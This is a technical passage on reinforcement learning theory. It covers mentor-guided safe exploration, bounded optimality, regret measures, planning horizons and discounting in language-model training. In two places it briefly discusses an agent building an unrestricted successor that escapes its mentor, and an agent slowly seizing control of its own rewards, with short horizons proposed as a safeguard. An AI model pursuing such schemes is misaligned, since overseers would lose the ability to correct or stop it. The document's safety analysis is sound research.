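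| Numbers per state (n) | Exponent of T | Bound per step after a million steps | Steps until the bound is 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 0.93 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected before deployment could reduce the number of questions considerably.

Regret here is measured against the mentor, who may be far from optimal. If the mentor takes the door to Hell, the agent follows and has no regret. Kosoy's theorem rules out such an advisor and guarantees nearly optimal reward. Plaut and colleagues allow any mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor.

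Endless interaction raises a further difficulty, because the agent chooses ε and k for a given T, and the total risk tends to zero only as T grows. Plaut and colleagues suggest restarting with T doubled each time, as with FOCUS. But a catastrophe in an early round affects all later ones, and the risks of all the rounds add up to a fixed amount that is small only if the first T is large.

### Mentors in general environments

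In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proposed *Mentee*, a mentor-guided agent that works in general environments, which may have no observable states. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a one in five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and the mentor acted on about 7 per cent of Mentee's steps.

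However, Mentee is safe only in how it explores. It may still fall into a trap when it acts to gain reward, because it may wrongly predict the result of its action. Its guarantee also compares it with a mentor who starts from the agent's current position, so an agent in Hell would satisfy the guarantee.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds a separate safety guarantee, and requires neither finitely many states nor a measure of similarity. Its agent is a variant of AIXI whose prior also allows a large negative reward, −M, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

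For any simple event that has not happened yet, the universal prior gives some weight to environments in which the event brings a reward of −M for ever, and the history contains no evidence against them. The dogmatic prior relied on the same kind of threat, but here it serves as a safeguard. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −M for ever, its expected value is at most 1 − (M + 1)p. A mentor takes over whenever this value is −1 or lower. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a program of K bits can recognise an event and M is at least 2^(K+C) for some constant C, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has.

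The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor from time to time to learn. With γ = 0.99, mentors control about 70 per cent of the steps around step one million and about 4 per cent around step 10¹². On all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's value is close to or above the best mentor's. This comparison too starts from the agent's current position, so only the safety theorem offers protection against traps.

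Making the agent safer weakens the guarantee on its performance. To guard against an event that takes 20 bits to describe, M must be at least about a million, even if C is zero. The bound on the agent's shortfall grows with the square of M, and with this M it exceeds the greatest possible shortfall for more than 10³⁸ steps. The agent also cannot be computed, and it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors could not. Ebtekar and Cohen do not rule out that the agent might build a successor without the same restriction, in which case a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

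## How should an agent be judged when the world is too large for it to learn?

The guarantees described so far assume that an agent has enough memory and computing power to use whatever it learns. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, that the real world is much more complex than anything an agent inside it can represent. Such an agent cannot store an optimal policy, and however long it learns, it keeps meeting situations that its current policy handles badly.

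Behdin and colleagues give the example of Cursor Tab, a program that suggests a programmer's next edits and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its makers collect users' reactions and update the program in cycles of up to two hours. With this method, the program made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Behdin and colleagues add that a fixed policy is enough in some small worlds, such as checkers, which one program has solved completely.

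### Coins that keep changing

Kumar and colleagues illustrate endless learning with the version of the coin environment in which new coins replace old ones. Suppose the agent knows that coin 1 has a bias of 0.8. Coin 2 either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Before each toss, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new coin of the same kind replaces coin 2 without the agent being told.

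If coin 2 has just landed tails, its next toss will land heads with probability 0.0005, so tossing it again at once is a waste. But a good coin 2 lasts 2,000 steps on average before a bad one takes its place, so it is worth looking for. The best plan is to toss coin 1 for a while, try coin 2 once, and stay with it for as long as it lands heads. If the agent tries coin 2 on the nth step after each tails, it finds a good coin with probability p = (1 − 0.999ⁿ)/2, and its average reward is

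0.8 + (400p − 0.8)/(n + 2000p).

The denominator is the average number of steps from one tails to the next. In that time the agent gains an extra 0.2 on each of about 2000p heads and loses 0.8 on the single tails.

| Steps until the agent tries coin 2 again (n) | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.860 |
| 128 (the best choice) | 0.894 |
| 1,000 | 0.877 |
| 10,000 | 0.818 |
| Never | 0.800 |

Taking too long to discover a good coin lowers average reward. Doubling the wait after every tails would be sensible with fixed coins, but here it would lower the agent's average reward towards 0.8.

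A policy that always knew the current coin 2 would earn 1 per step half the time and 0.8 the rest, for an average of 0.9. The best possible learner falls short of this by about 0.0064 per step, or 6,400 over a million steps. Kumar and colleagues say that regret *persists* in such environments. It grows in proportion to time, so no learner can have sublinear regret against this policy.

The size of persistent regret is a poor measure of how good the agent is. Suppose the chance of replacement rises to 0.999 per step. The last toss of coin 2 then gives the agent almost no information about the next one, and the best policy is always to toss coin 1. An agent that follows this policy never learns anything and makes no mistakes, yet it earns 0.1 less per step than the policy that always knows the current coin. Its regret is about 16 times as large as that of the best learner in the slowly changing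 environment.

When the agent doesn't know the chance of replacement, it first has to find out how long its information stays useful. Kumar and colleagues tested the value of this knowledge on two slot machines with drifting average payouts, comparing Thompson sampling with *predictive sampling*, a variant that explores less when information goes out of date quickly. Both methods were given the rate of drift. Predictive sampling earned more over 200 steps, and its lead was larger when information went out of date sooner.

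### Persistent regret in a world that stays the same

A small agent may have persistent regret even when nothing in its environment changes. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Each bit differs from the one before with a fixed probability, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. An agent with plenty of memory soon works out which it is and is then right 90 per cent of the time.

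An agent with a single bit of memory can store the latest observation, but then it has no room to record how often the bits change. If it always predicts that the next bit will be the same, it is right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent on average. Another rule does better than storing the latest observation, which Kumar and colleagues take to be the best use of the bit. The agent predicts 1 at every step, except that it predicts 0 just after correctly predicting a 1. It needs to remember only its current prediction, and it is right 58 per cent of the time on average.

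With a second bit of memory, the agent can store the latest observation and whether it differed from the one before. If it predicts that the same thing will happen again, it is right 82 per cent of the time. Each of these agents has persistent regret relative to the 90 per cent that an agent with more memory could reach. A designer working within a memory limit needs to know how well an agent uses the memory it has.

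### The best program for a given machine

One response is to compare an agent only with others that could run on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a program *bounded-optimal* for a machine M and a set of environments E if it has the highest value of all the programs that M can run:

V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that runs on M.

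Here V is the average value of what happens when M runs the program, weighted by the given probability of each environment. Time spent thinking counts against the program, because the environment can change in the meantime. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with a chess program that would eventually find the best move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent can't avoid the problem by first working out how long to think, since that calculation takes time too.

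A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold roughly 2^67,000,000 different programs. At least one of these programs has the highest expected score at chess against human grandmasters under tournament rules. Bounded optimality, which requires only the best program the machine can run, is therefore always attainable, unlike the ideal of choosing the best action at every moment.

The best program depends on the machine. In a small example from Russell and Subramanian, an agent can use any of three procedures to choose an action, and the slower ones choose better. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent gets no reward if it hasn't chosen by then. The table shows the expected reward from each procedure on the original machine and on one that runs twice as fast.

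| Procedure | Reward if it finishes | Running time | Expected reward | Expected reward at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

Procedure B is best on the original machine and C on the faster one. In this example, the agent gains nothing by running several procedures one after another and using the best answer so far.

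If the environment is known, and both it and the machine have finitely many states, a designer can in principle find a bounded-optimal program even for an endless interaction, by calculating the average reward of every program and picking the program with the highest. This avoids the undecidability results for hidden states, because the list of programs is finite. In practice the list is far too long to search. If the designer doesn't know the environment, the probabilities in V must also come from a prior, and a different prior may select a different program.

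Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for all but simple agents, so they also define an asymptotic version. It resembles the way computer scientists compare algorithms, where a constant factor in running time doesn't matter. A program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

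V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

V* is a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the machine M with k times the speed or memory. The program's V* on kM is at least as high as any rival's V* on M.

This version is much easier to satisfy. Suppose a designer has a good program for each possible deadline but doesn't know which deadline will apply. The agent can run the program for a one-second deadline, then those for two, four and eight seconds, and so on. If the actual deadline is t, the first program designed for at least t seconds was designed for less than 2t. That program and all the earlier ones together take less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, the agent always finishes that program by the deadline.

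However, the definition sets no limit on k, so a program may qualify even if it needs a machine a million times faster. That is a serious weakness in a big world, where the designer may already be using the largest machine available.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, avoids choosing a single machine by comparing systems' performance across all possible amounts of work. One system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance the other reaches, using no more work. The comparison also has to fix how much outside information each system gets, because a hint can replace a long calculation. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. For example, procedure B gives an answer after five seconds, when C has none, but only C ever reaches 0.7.

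### Average reward under a limit on computing

Kumar and colleagues apply the same idea to endless learning by looking for the agent that earns the highest average reward within a limit on computing. They limit the computing at each step because the history keeps growing, and rereading it would eventually exceed any fixed limit. The agent has to act on a summary, and under this standard it should keep only what will help it later. Forgetting lowers average reward only if the agent needs the lost information again and can't relearn it quickly, though researchers often treat forgetting as a defect in itself and test an agent on everything it has ever learnt.

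Kumar and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. In each task they rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random way and shuffled the labels, so every 3 might be labelled a 5. What a neural network learnt under one arrangement was therefore of little use under a different one. The first arrangement returned in every second task, and the arrangements in between appeared only once. At each step the network received 16 images and made one training update on these and 16 more from a store of past images. Each arrangement had 400 different images, so in a task of 2,000 steps the network received each image 80 times, enough to learn them all.

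The first experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, with results averaged over three runs. One agent could store a million images and another only 1,000. The agent with the smaller store soon forgot the tasks that appeared only once, while the other remembered them. But their average accuracy was about the same, because those tasks never returned.

Another agent started afresh after every task, with a new network and an empty store. It did worse than an agent that kept everything when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but only slightly worse when they lasted 20,000, because relearning took up a small part of each longer task. Kumar and colleagues then kept the longer tasks and reduced the hidden layers to 100, 25 and 10 units. As the networks shrank, the agent that started afresh overtook the one that kept everything. With 10 units, the agent that kept everything became less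 accurate over time, because its network had too little room to both remember old tasks and learn new ones.

The experiment shows that forgetting can be right, but its design means the agent loses unusually little by forgetting. The shuffled pixels and labels leave little that could carry over between tasks. The agent that starts afresh also does so exactly when the task changes, whereas an agent in use would have to detect the change itself. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) argues more generally that the field's artificial environments change in unnatural ways and are poor models of a small agent in a large world.

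The result of a comparison may also depend on which resource the designer limits. Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave that choice open, though in most of their analysis they limit the number of arithmetic operations per step. The agents with large and small stores make the same training updates, so a limit on those operations affects them equally, but a limit on memory might rule out the agent with the larger store. *The World Is Bigger!* objects that explicit limits can be ad hoc and may reduce the benefit of making an agent larger. It proposes studying agents that are part of their environment, which constrains them whatever their capacity.

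### Three kinds of regret

A designer can also keep regret as the measure and choose a comparator that the agent has a chance of matching. *External regret* compares the agent with the best single action on the steps as they actually happened:

the highest total r₁(a) + r₂(a) + … + r_T(a) for any one action a, minus the agent's own total.

Here rₜ(a) is the reward that action a would have earned at step t, given everything that had happened before. In the slowly changing coin environment, an agent that always tosses coin 1 earns 0.8 per step. It has no external regret on average, because always tossing coin 2 would earn only 0.5, but it could earn 0.894. A single fixed action is therefore too easy a comparator, although the policy that is given the current coin at every step was too demanding.

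External regret also ignores how the agent's actions change later conditions. Behdin and colleagues point out that each match Lyft's system makes moves a driver, which changes the matches available next. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced *policy regret* in 2012 to account for such effects. It compares the agent's total reward with what it would have received by following the alternative from the first step, with the environment responding to those actions instead.

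The *deviation regret* of Bowling and Elelimy lies between these two measures. They treat every point in the agent's history as the start of a new environment, the one the agent then faces. A *deviation* φ is a systematic change to the agent's behaviour. Whenever the agent would use a policy π, it uses φ(π) instead. The regret for not making this change is

ρ(φ) = (1/T) · Σ [G(φ, hₜ) − G(hₜ)], summed over steps t = 1 to T.

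G(hₜ) is the expected discounted sum of the agent's rewards from its actual history hₜ onwards, and G(φ, hₜ) is the same sum if the agent applies φ from that point. Both sums stop after H steps, where H is large enough that later rewards carry little weight. Bowling and Elelimy call an agent *hindsight rational* for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them approaches zero in the long run, in every environment. The simplest deviations replace the agent's actions with those of one fixed policy.

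### A case in which the measures disagree

In the earlier game, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. One possible opponent cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. Another cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects forever. Against either opponent, an agent that always defects gets 4 at the first step and 1 at every later step.

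External regret holds the opponent's moves fixed. Defecting was the better reply to every one of them, so the agent has no external regret. Policy regret compares the agent with one that cooperated from the start. Cooperating would have earned 3 per step against either opponent, so the agent's policy regret is about 2 per step.

Deviation regret depends on the opponent. With γ = 0.9, if the agent starts cooperating with the copying opponent, it gets 0 once and then 3 at every step, for a discounted sum of 27. If it keeps defecting, the sum is 10. The difference is 17, or 1.7 per step after dividing by the total weight of 10. The unforgiving opponent will defect whatever the agent does now. Cooperating would have been better only at the first step, and that one step's effect on the average disappears.

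| Regret per step, in the long run | Opponent that copies | Opponent that never forgives |
|---|---|---|
| External regret | 0 | 0 |
| Deviation regret, γ = 0.9 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Policy regret | 2 | 2 |

Deviation regret thus detects mistakes that the agent can still correct. It does not detect permanent damage, just as asymptotic optimality did not penalize the agent that had already entered Hell. The discount factor also matters, because cooperating with the copying opponent no longer looks worthwhile if γ is below 1/3.

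### Objections to deviation regret

Bowling and Elelimy consider the objection that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. They reply that an agent that randomises will sometimes act as the deviation prescribes, and that those occasions can be given extra weight. If an agent cooperates on a tenth of its steps, for example, each of those steps counts ten times. The resulting estimate is correct on average and has bounded variance.

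However, that bound can be enormous. With γ = 0.9, about the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. An agent that cooperates with probability 1/2, independently at each step, would cooperate 44 times in a row in only about one attempt in 18 trillion. The bound is more practical if the agent chooses a policy at random and keeps to it for a whole effective horizon, as Thompson sampling does.

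Another objection is that the agent would have met different situations if it had made the change all along. Bowling and Elelimy accept this, but say that a comparison in the situations it actually met still has a clear meaning. Some existing methods for learning about one policy while following another use the same kind of comparison. In some settings, an agent whose external regret vanishes must also have vanishing policy regret. The measure also doesn't require knowing how the environment would have responded to a different past, which can't be determined from a single history.

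Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure does not rank agents. Against the unforgiving opponent, for example, an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects both have no deviation regret in the long run, but the first earns 3 per step and the second earns 1. Policy regret can compare them because its comparator does not depend on what the agent did. Bowling and Elelimy think a partial order may be possible, but they recommend their measure mainly for judging whether an agent adapts well to its circumstances.

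The designer also has to choose which deviations to include in the test. If the only alternatives are always tossing coin 1 and always tossing coin 2, the agent that always tosses coin 1 is hindsight rational in the changing coin environment. The test reveals its loss only if the set includes a policy that returns to coin 2 from time to time and keeps tossing it while it lands heads. A larger set makes the test stricter, but the agent needs more computing power to consider every alternative.

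### Learners with low regret and low reward

Low external regret does not guarantee high reward, even if an agent's actions have no effect on later conditions. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?* (Abdelraouf and Shamma, 2026) studies learners that divide their effort between several actions and observe each action's payoff. One learning rule, *replicator dynamics*, keeps a running total of each action's payoffs and puts more effort into actions with higher totals. Its regret never exceeds a fixed constant, whatever the payoffs, while three other learning rules lack this guarantee.

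Abdelraouf and Shamma compare all four in two environments with two actions each. In the first environment, action 1 gives a reward of sin t at time t, which swings between 1 and −1, and action 2 always gives 0.5. In the second, the actions give sin t and −sin t. The table shows the long-run average reward.

| Learning rule | Guarantees finite regret | Payoffs sin t and 0.5 | Payoffs sin t and −sin t |
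|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | no | 0.374 | 0.18 |
| Smith | no | 0.453 | 0.33 |
| Target projection | no | 0.467 | 0.18 |

When one action is steadily better on average, replicator dynamics settles on it and does best. When the payoffs are sin t and −sin t, each action averages zero, so a learner that also averages zero has no regret. Replicator dynamics averages zero here because it follows the actions' running totals, which respond too late. An action's total is as high while its payoff is negative as while it is positive, so the gains and losses cancel. A learner that always chose the better action would earn 0.64 on average.

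Abdelraouf and Shamma also prove that a modified replicator dynamics, which adjusts for the recent trend in payoffs, has earned at least as much as the original by any point in time, whatever the payoffs. Checking only whether regret vanishes would not distinguish the two learners.

### Testing efficient rivals

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer propose a standard that rules out such missed opportunities. For each in a series of decisions, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. Its rivals are all the rules that a computer can calculate efficiently and that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

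- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a rival keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent keeps testing the rival by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the rival only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises.

Suppose the payoffs are again sin t and −sin t, and the agent makes a decision at short, regular intervals. An efficient rival can recommend whichever action had the higher payoff last time and promise an average reward of almost 0.64. The rewards match this promise whenever the agent tests the rival, so an agent whose average reward is 0 fails the standard.

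The standard also doesn't penalize an agent for missing rewards that it could never have obtained. For example, the environment built against a deterministic program rewards only the action that the program does not choose. With two actions, always taking one of them would have earned an average of at least 1/2 per step if the rewards at each step were held fixed, so external regret is large. But a rival that predicts a reward of 1 fails every test, because the environment also anticipates the agent's action during the test and gives it no reward. The agent meets the standard if it expects no reward. Similarly, an agent can learn to value a bet on a remote digit of π at its average payoff if no efficient rule predicts the digit.

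The agent has to run its rivals to test them, so its computing time must eventually outgrow that of each rival. An agent with a fixed amount of computing per step therefore cannot meet the standard against every rival that stays within the same limit. The tests can also become arbitrarily rare, provided they never stop, so the standard has no deadline by which the agent must do well.

The standard also falls short because each promise covers only the reward from a single decision. In the slowly changing coin environment, a toss of coin 2 soon after tails is worth making only for the information it may provide, and no rival can accurately promise more than 0.8 for that toss. An agent can therefore meet the standard while trying coin 2 less and less often, and its average reward then falls towards 0.8. Similarly, a rival that recommends cooperating with the copying opponent fails if the agent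 tests it on one step at a time, because the reward for cooperating comes one step later.

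## What is gained and lost by looking only a finite distance ahead?

An agent that judges each decision only by its immediate reward ignores any reward that comes even one step later. Looking further ahead helps but takes more computing, so in practice designers limit how far ahead the agent looks. If they discount future rewards, they can calculate the most reward the agent could lose because of this limit.

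### The truncation bound

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and measure values on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier. Suppose two policies choose the same actions for the first k steps, whatever they observe. They have the same expected rewards on those steps, so their values can differ only because of later ones. The later steps carry

(γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + …)/(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γᵏ

of the total weight. Even if one policy gets a reward of 1 at every later step and the other gets 0, their values differ by only γᵏ. This is the *truncation bound*, which Leike and Hutter state for any discount function. They need it for their result on dogmatic priors: to bring AIXI's value close to that of a chosen policy, the prior only has to hold AIXI to that policy for k steps.

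An agent that plans the best possible k steps and then acts arbitrarily loses at most γᵏ. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, it must plan 459 steps ahead when γ is 0.99 and 4,603 when γ is 0.999. An agent that replans at every step can lose up to γᵏ/(1 − γ) in total, so it must look 917 steps ahead for the same guarantee when γ is 0.99.

Authors measure the effective horizon in different ways. In this example, the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) counts the steps that carry half the weight, which gives 69. Another common measure is 1/(1 − γ), which gives 100.

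The bound is also useful in proofs about agents that don't limit how far ahead they look. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) studies a method that estimates an MDP from data and solves it for the infinite future. The proof compares this infinite problem with a finite one. If γ is 0.99 and the total error allowed is 0.01, the finite problem has 600 steps, and ignoring later steps accounts for at most a quarter of that error.

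### Four ways to limit the future

Discounting gives every later step some weight, however small. A designer can instead ignore all rewards after a certain point, and can choose that point in several ways.

| Arrangement | Rewards that count at step t | Can the agent change its mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline at step m | steps t to m, equally | no |
| Moving horizon of H steps | steps t to t + H − 1, equally | yes |
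| Episodes | steps t to the end of the current episode | not within an episode |
| Discounting | all later steps, with weights 1, γ, γ², … | no |

A fixed deadline requires the designer to know the agent's lifetime in advance, but as Hutter points out, people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it performs.

Episodes often come with a *reset*, which returns the environment to its initial state, but they don't have to. Without a reset, the agent has no reason to leave the environment in a good state for the next episode.

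A moving horizon can make an agent abandon its plans. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when the relative weights of any two future steps stay the same as time passes. With a deadline at step 100, steps 45 and 60 count equally while both lie ahead. With a moving horizon of ten steps, an agent at step 40 gives weight to step 45 and none to step 60, but at step 51 it gives weight to step 60. Robert Strotz had shown in the 1950s that if the weights depend only on the delay, discounting by a constant factor is the only consistent rule. Lattimore and Hutter add that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, do the agent little harm.

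### A horizon that the agent never reaches

A moving horizon can leave an agent with no reward in the earlier game with the actions "wait" and "take", where taking at step t brings a single reward of 1 − 1/t. Lattimore and Hutter use almost the same game. Suppose the agent looks two steps ahead. At step 10 it could take for 0.9, but taking at step 11 would give 0.909, so it waits. At step 11 it waits again, because taking at step 12 would give still more. The same happens at every later step, so the agent never takes.

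A longer horizon doesn't help. An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead always plans to take the reward at the last step it can see, but that step moves later each time it replans, so it never takes the reward. If it carried out its first plan to the end before making another, it would take the reward at step 1,000 and get 0.999. An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.999 per step takes the reward at step 32 and gets 0.97.

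Chess programs often use a moving horizon, searching to a fixed depth and then searching again after each move. Lattimore and Hutter note that this seldom causes serious trouble, presumably because few strategic games reward endless postponement.

### Investments that pay off too late

A consistent agent can still be too short-sighted. Suppose it can either stay put for a reward of 1/2 at every step, or make an investment that brings nothing for k steps and a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. If it discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step, it invests when γᵏ > 1/2. With γ = 0.99, it invests if k is 68 but refuses if k is 69, and by refusing it collects almost 500,000 less reward over a million steps.

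This is consistent with the truncation bound, which caps the loss of *discounted* value. When the discount factor gives the distant future almost no weight, an agent can lose almost all of its later reward without losing much value. Raising γ to 0.999 only moves the limit to 692 steps. Hutter makes the same point with games, where a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

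Hutter also proves that if an agent's long-run average reward and the discounted value of its remaining rewards both converge, they converge to the same limit, whatever the discount function. This result equates two measures of a single reward stream, so it doesn't remove the conflict over which stream to choose. The agent that refuses the investment eventually scores 1/2 on both measures, and the agent that invests eventually scores 1 on both. The discounted agent still refuses, because it compares the streams at the moment of choice, when the 69 steps without reward lie directly ahead.

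Another option is to let the horizon grow with the agent's age. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* recommends this to avoid choosing a time scale in advance. In simulations for *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), an agent with a growing horizon at first took small immediate rewards and later waited for a larger one. However, Lattimore and Hutter showed that a growing horizon can prevent any deterministic policy from achieving even weak asymptotic optimality.

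### When a shorter horizon earns more

The agents in these examples predict the results of their actions correctly. An agent that plans with an inaccurate model can do better by looking less far ahead, even if the designer cares about the long run.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or start a series of 20 moves, which brings a reward of 5 if every move succeeds. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, so the series is worth 5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.61, on average. An agent that looks 20 moves ahead has to estimate the success rate, here from ten trials. With probability 0.35 all ten succeed, and the agent concludes that moves never fail and starts the series. On average it earns 0.86, while an agent that looks only one move ahead earns 1. With 1,000 trials, the far-sighted agent would wrongly start the series less than 1 per cent of the time. If each move succeeded with probability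 0.95, the far-sighted agent would earn more even with ten trials.

In 2015 Nan Jiang and colleagues proved a bound that describes this trade-off in MDPs, which *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates. The agent knows the rewards, estimates the transitions from data, and plans with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate it. Part of the bound grows as the planning discount factor falls, because the agent ignores more of the future. The other part shrinks, because fewer policies could be optimal and errors in the model are less likely to mislead the agent. At a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only immediate rewards, which it already knows, so errors in the estimated transitions don't affect its choices.

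The best planning horizon is therefore usually intermediate, and it gets longer as the model improves. *POMRL* (2022) finds that reliable prior knowledge of the transitions lengthens it, just as more data does. But lengthening the horizon helps only up to a point. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) measures how differently the environment behaves under a short-sighted policy and a Blackwell-optimal one. This difference disappears once the planning discount factor passes the Blackwell threshold. Beyond that threshold, a longer horizon can't improve the plan, but it still exposes the agent to errors in its model.

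A model may also be more accurate in some states than in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) let the agent learn how quickly the model's errors build up around each state and choose its horizon accordingly. This method learned more efficiently than the ones they compared it with.

Useful horizons can be very short. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner that used a learned model and started each new plan from the latest real observation. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on each of the four tasks tested. At 20 steps, the reward on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the planner's normal setting, and planning took three to five times as long.

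Learning algorithms can fail at long horizons for other reasons. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard algorithm got worse when γ rose above 0.99, although the task had a fixed length. The remedy was to learn a substitute reward so that an agent planning over a short horizon would still do well on the total original reward. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400.

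### When only the infinite sum is indifferent

Even an agent with a perfect model may do worse if its designer replaces a finite horizon with the infinite limit. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) provides an example. The paper studies rewards that a designer gives an agent for learning about its environment.

A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with a display that reveals nothing. It can't inspect later, but whichever it chooses, it will hear the alarm if it rings. The agent believes the alarm has a one-half chance of never ringing and that, if it does ring, each successive delay is half as likely as the one before. Its reward is the information it gains about the alarm,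 measured in bits.

The agent starts with two bits of uncertainty. Inspecting removes one at once, and listening gradually removes the other. If the agent plays instead, listening gradually removes both. Every policy therefore has the same undiscounted total of two bits, so an agent that maximises this total has no reason to inspect. For every γ below 1, and for every finite horizon, inspecting is strictly better. Its advantage is about 0.05 bits when γ is 0.99 and 0.006 when γ is 0.999, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. But an agent that never inspected can't tell whether the alarm will still ring, however long it has been silent.

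Changing the horizon, however, can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Viteri and colleagues also consider a reward that adds up how far the agent's probabilities move. Suppose the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Learning all four at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 each time, for a total of 3. The agent therefore prefers to learn less, both without discounting and for every γ from 0.9 upwards.

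### Discounting in the training of language models

A language model produces text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Models that reason write out intermediate steps before their final answer. In a common way of training them on mathematics, each response, including the intermediate steps, is one episode and each token is an action. The only reward for correctness comes at the end, when a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without discounting, the expected total reward is the probability of a correct answer, so a correct response of 2,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 200. The episode ends when the model finishes its response or reaches a token limit.

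Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use discounting to make the answers shorter. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and its correct answers have L tokens on average, the expected discounted reward is approximately

p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

The error in this approximation is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the token limit. When γ is very close to 1, answer length matters only in comparing equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues use this to prove that a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers.

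Unless the discount factor γ is extremely close to 1, discounting can favour a policy that uses fewer tokens over one that is more accurate. Suppose one policy is right 65 per cent of the time and always uses 490 tokens, while another is right 60 per cent of the time and always uses 200. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.9997.

In the experiments, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token. They didn't discount the final answer or the separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on one test fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the models sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised rapid changes to the policy, since a model rewarded for brevity may otherwise stop reasoning. To keep the comparison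 fair, they had the discounted models produce more answers in training where necessary, so that both versions learned from similar amounts of text.

They trained four small models with limits of 786 tokens for school problems (GSM8K), 2,048 for harder problems (MATH), and 4,096 for a mixed set that prepared the models for competition problems. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens without discounting | Tokens with discounting |
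|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

The answers became much shorter, with little change in accuracy on the larger tests. The gain on AIME 2025 is less convincing, because that competition has few problems. Accuracy also stayed about the same partly because Ayoub and colleagues searched for a γ that shortened the answers without lowering accuracy in training. With a smaller γ, a fifth model's answers became shorter still, but its accuracy fell.

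### Short horizons as a safety measure

A short horizon can also keep an agent from pursuing harmful schemes whose benefits come late. Suppose an agent could slowly gain control over its own rewards, with no benefit for 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the truncation bound limits the gain to about 0.00004, but the agent still prefers the scheme if it loses no other reward by pursuing it. If rewards after step 1,000 don't count, the gain is exactly zero.

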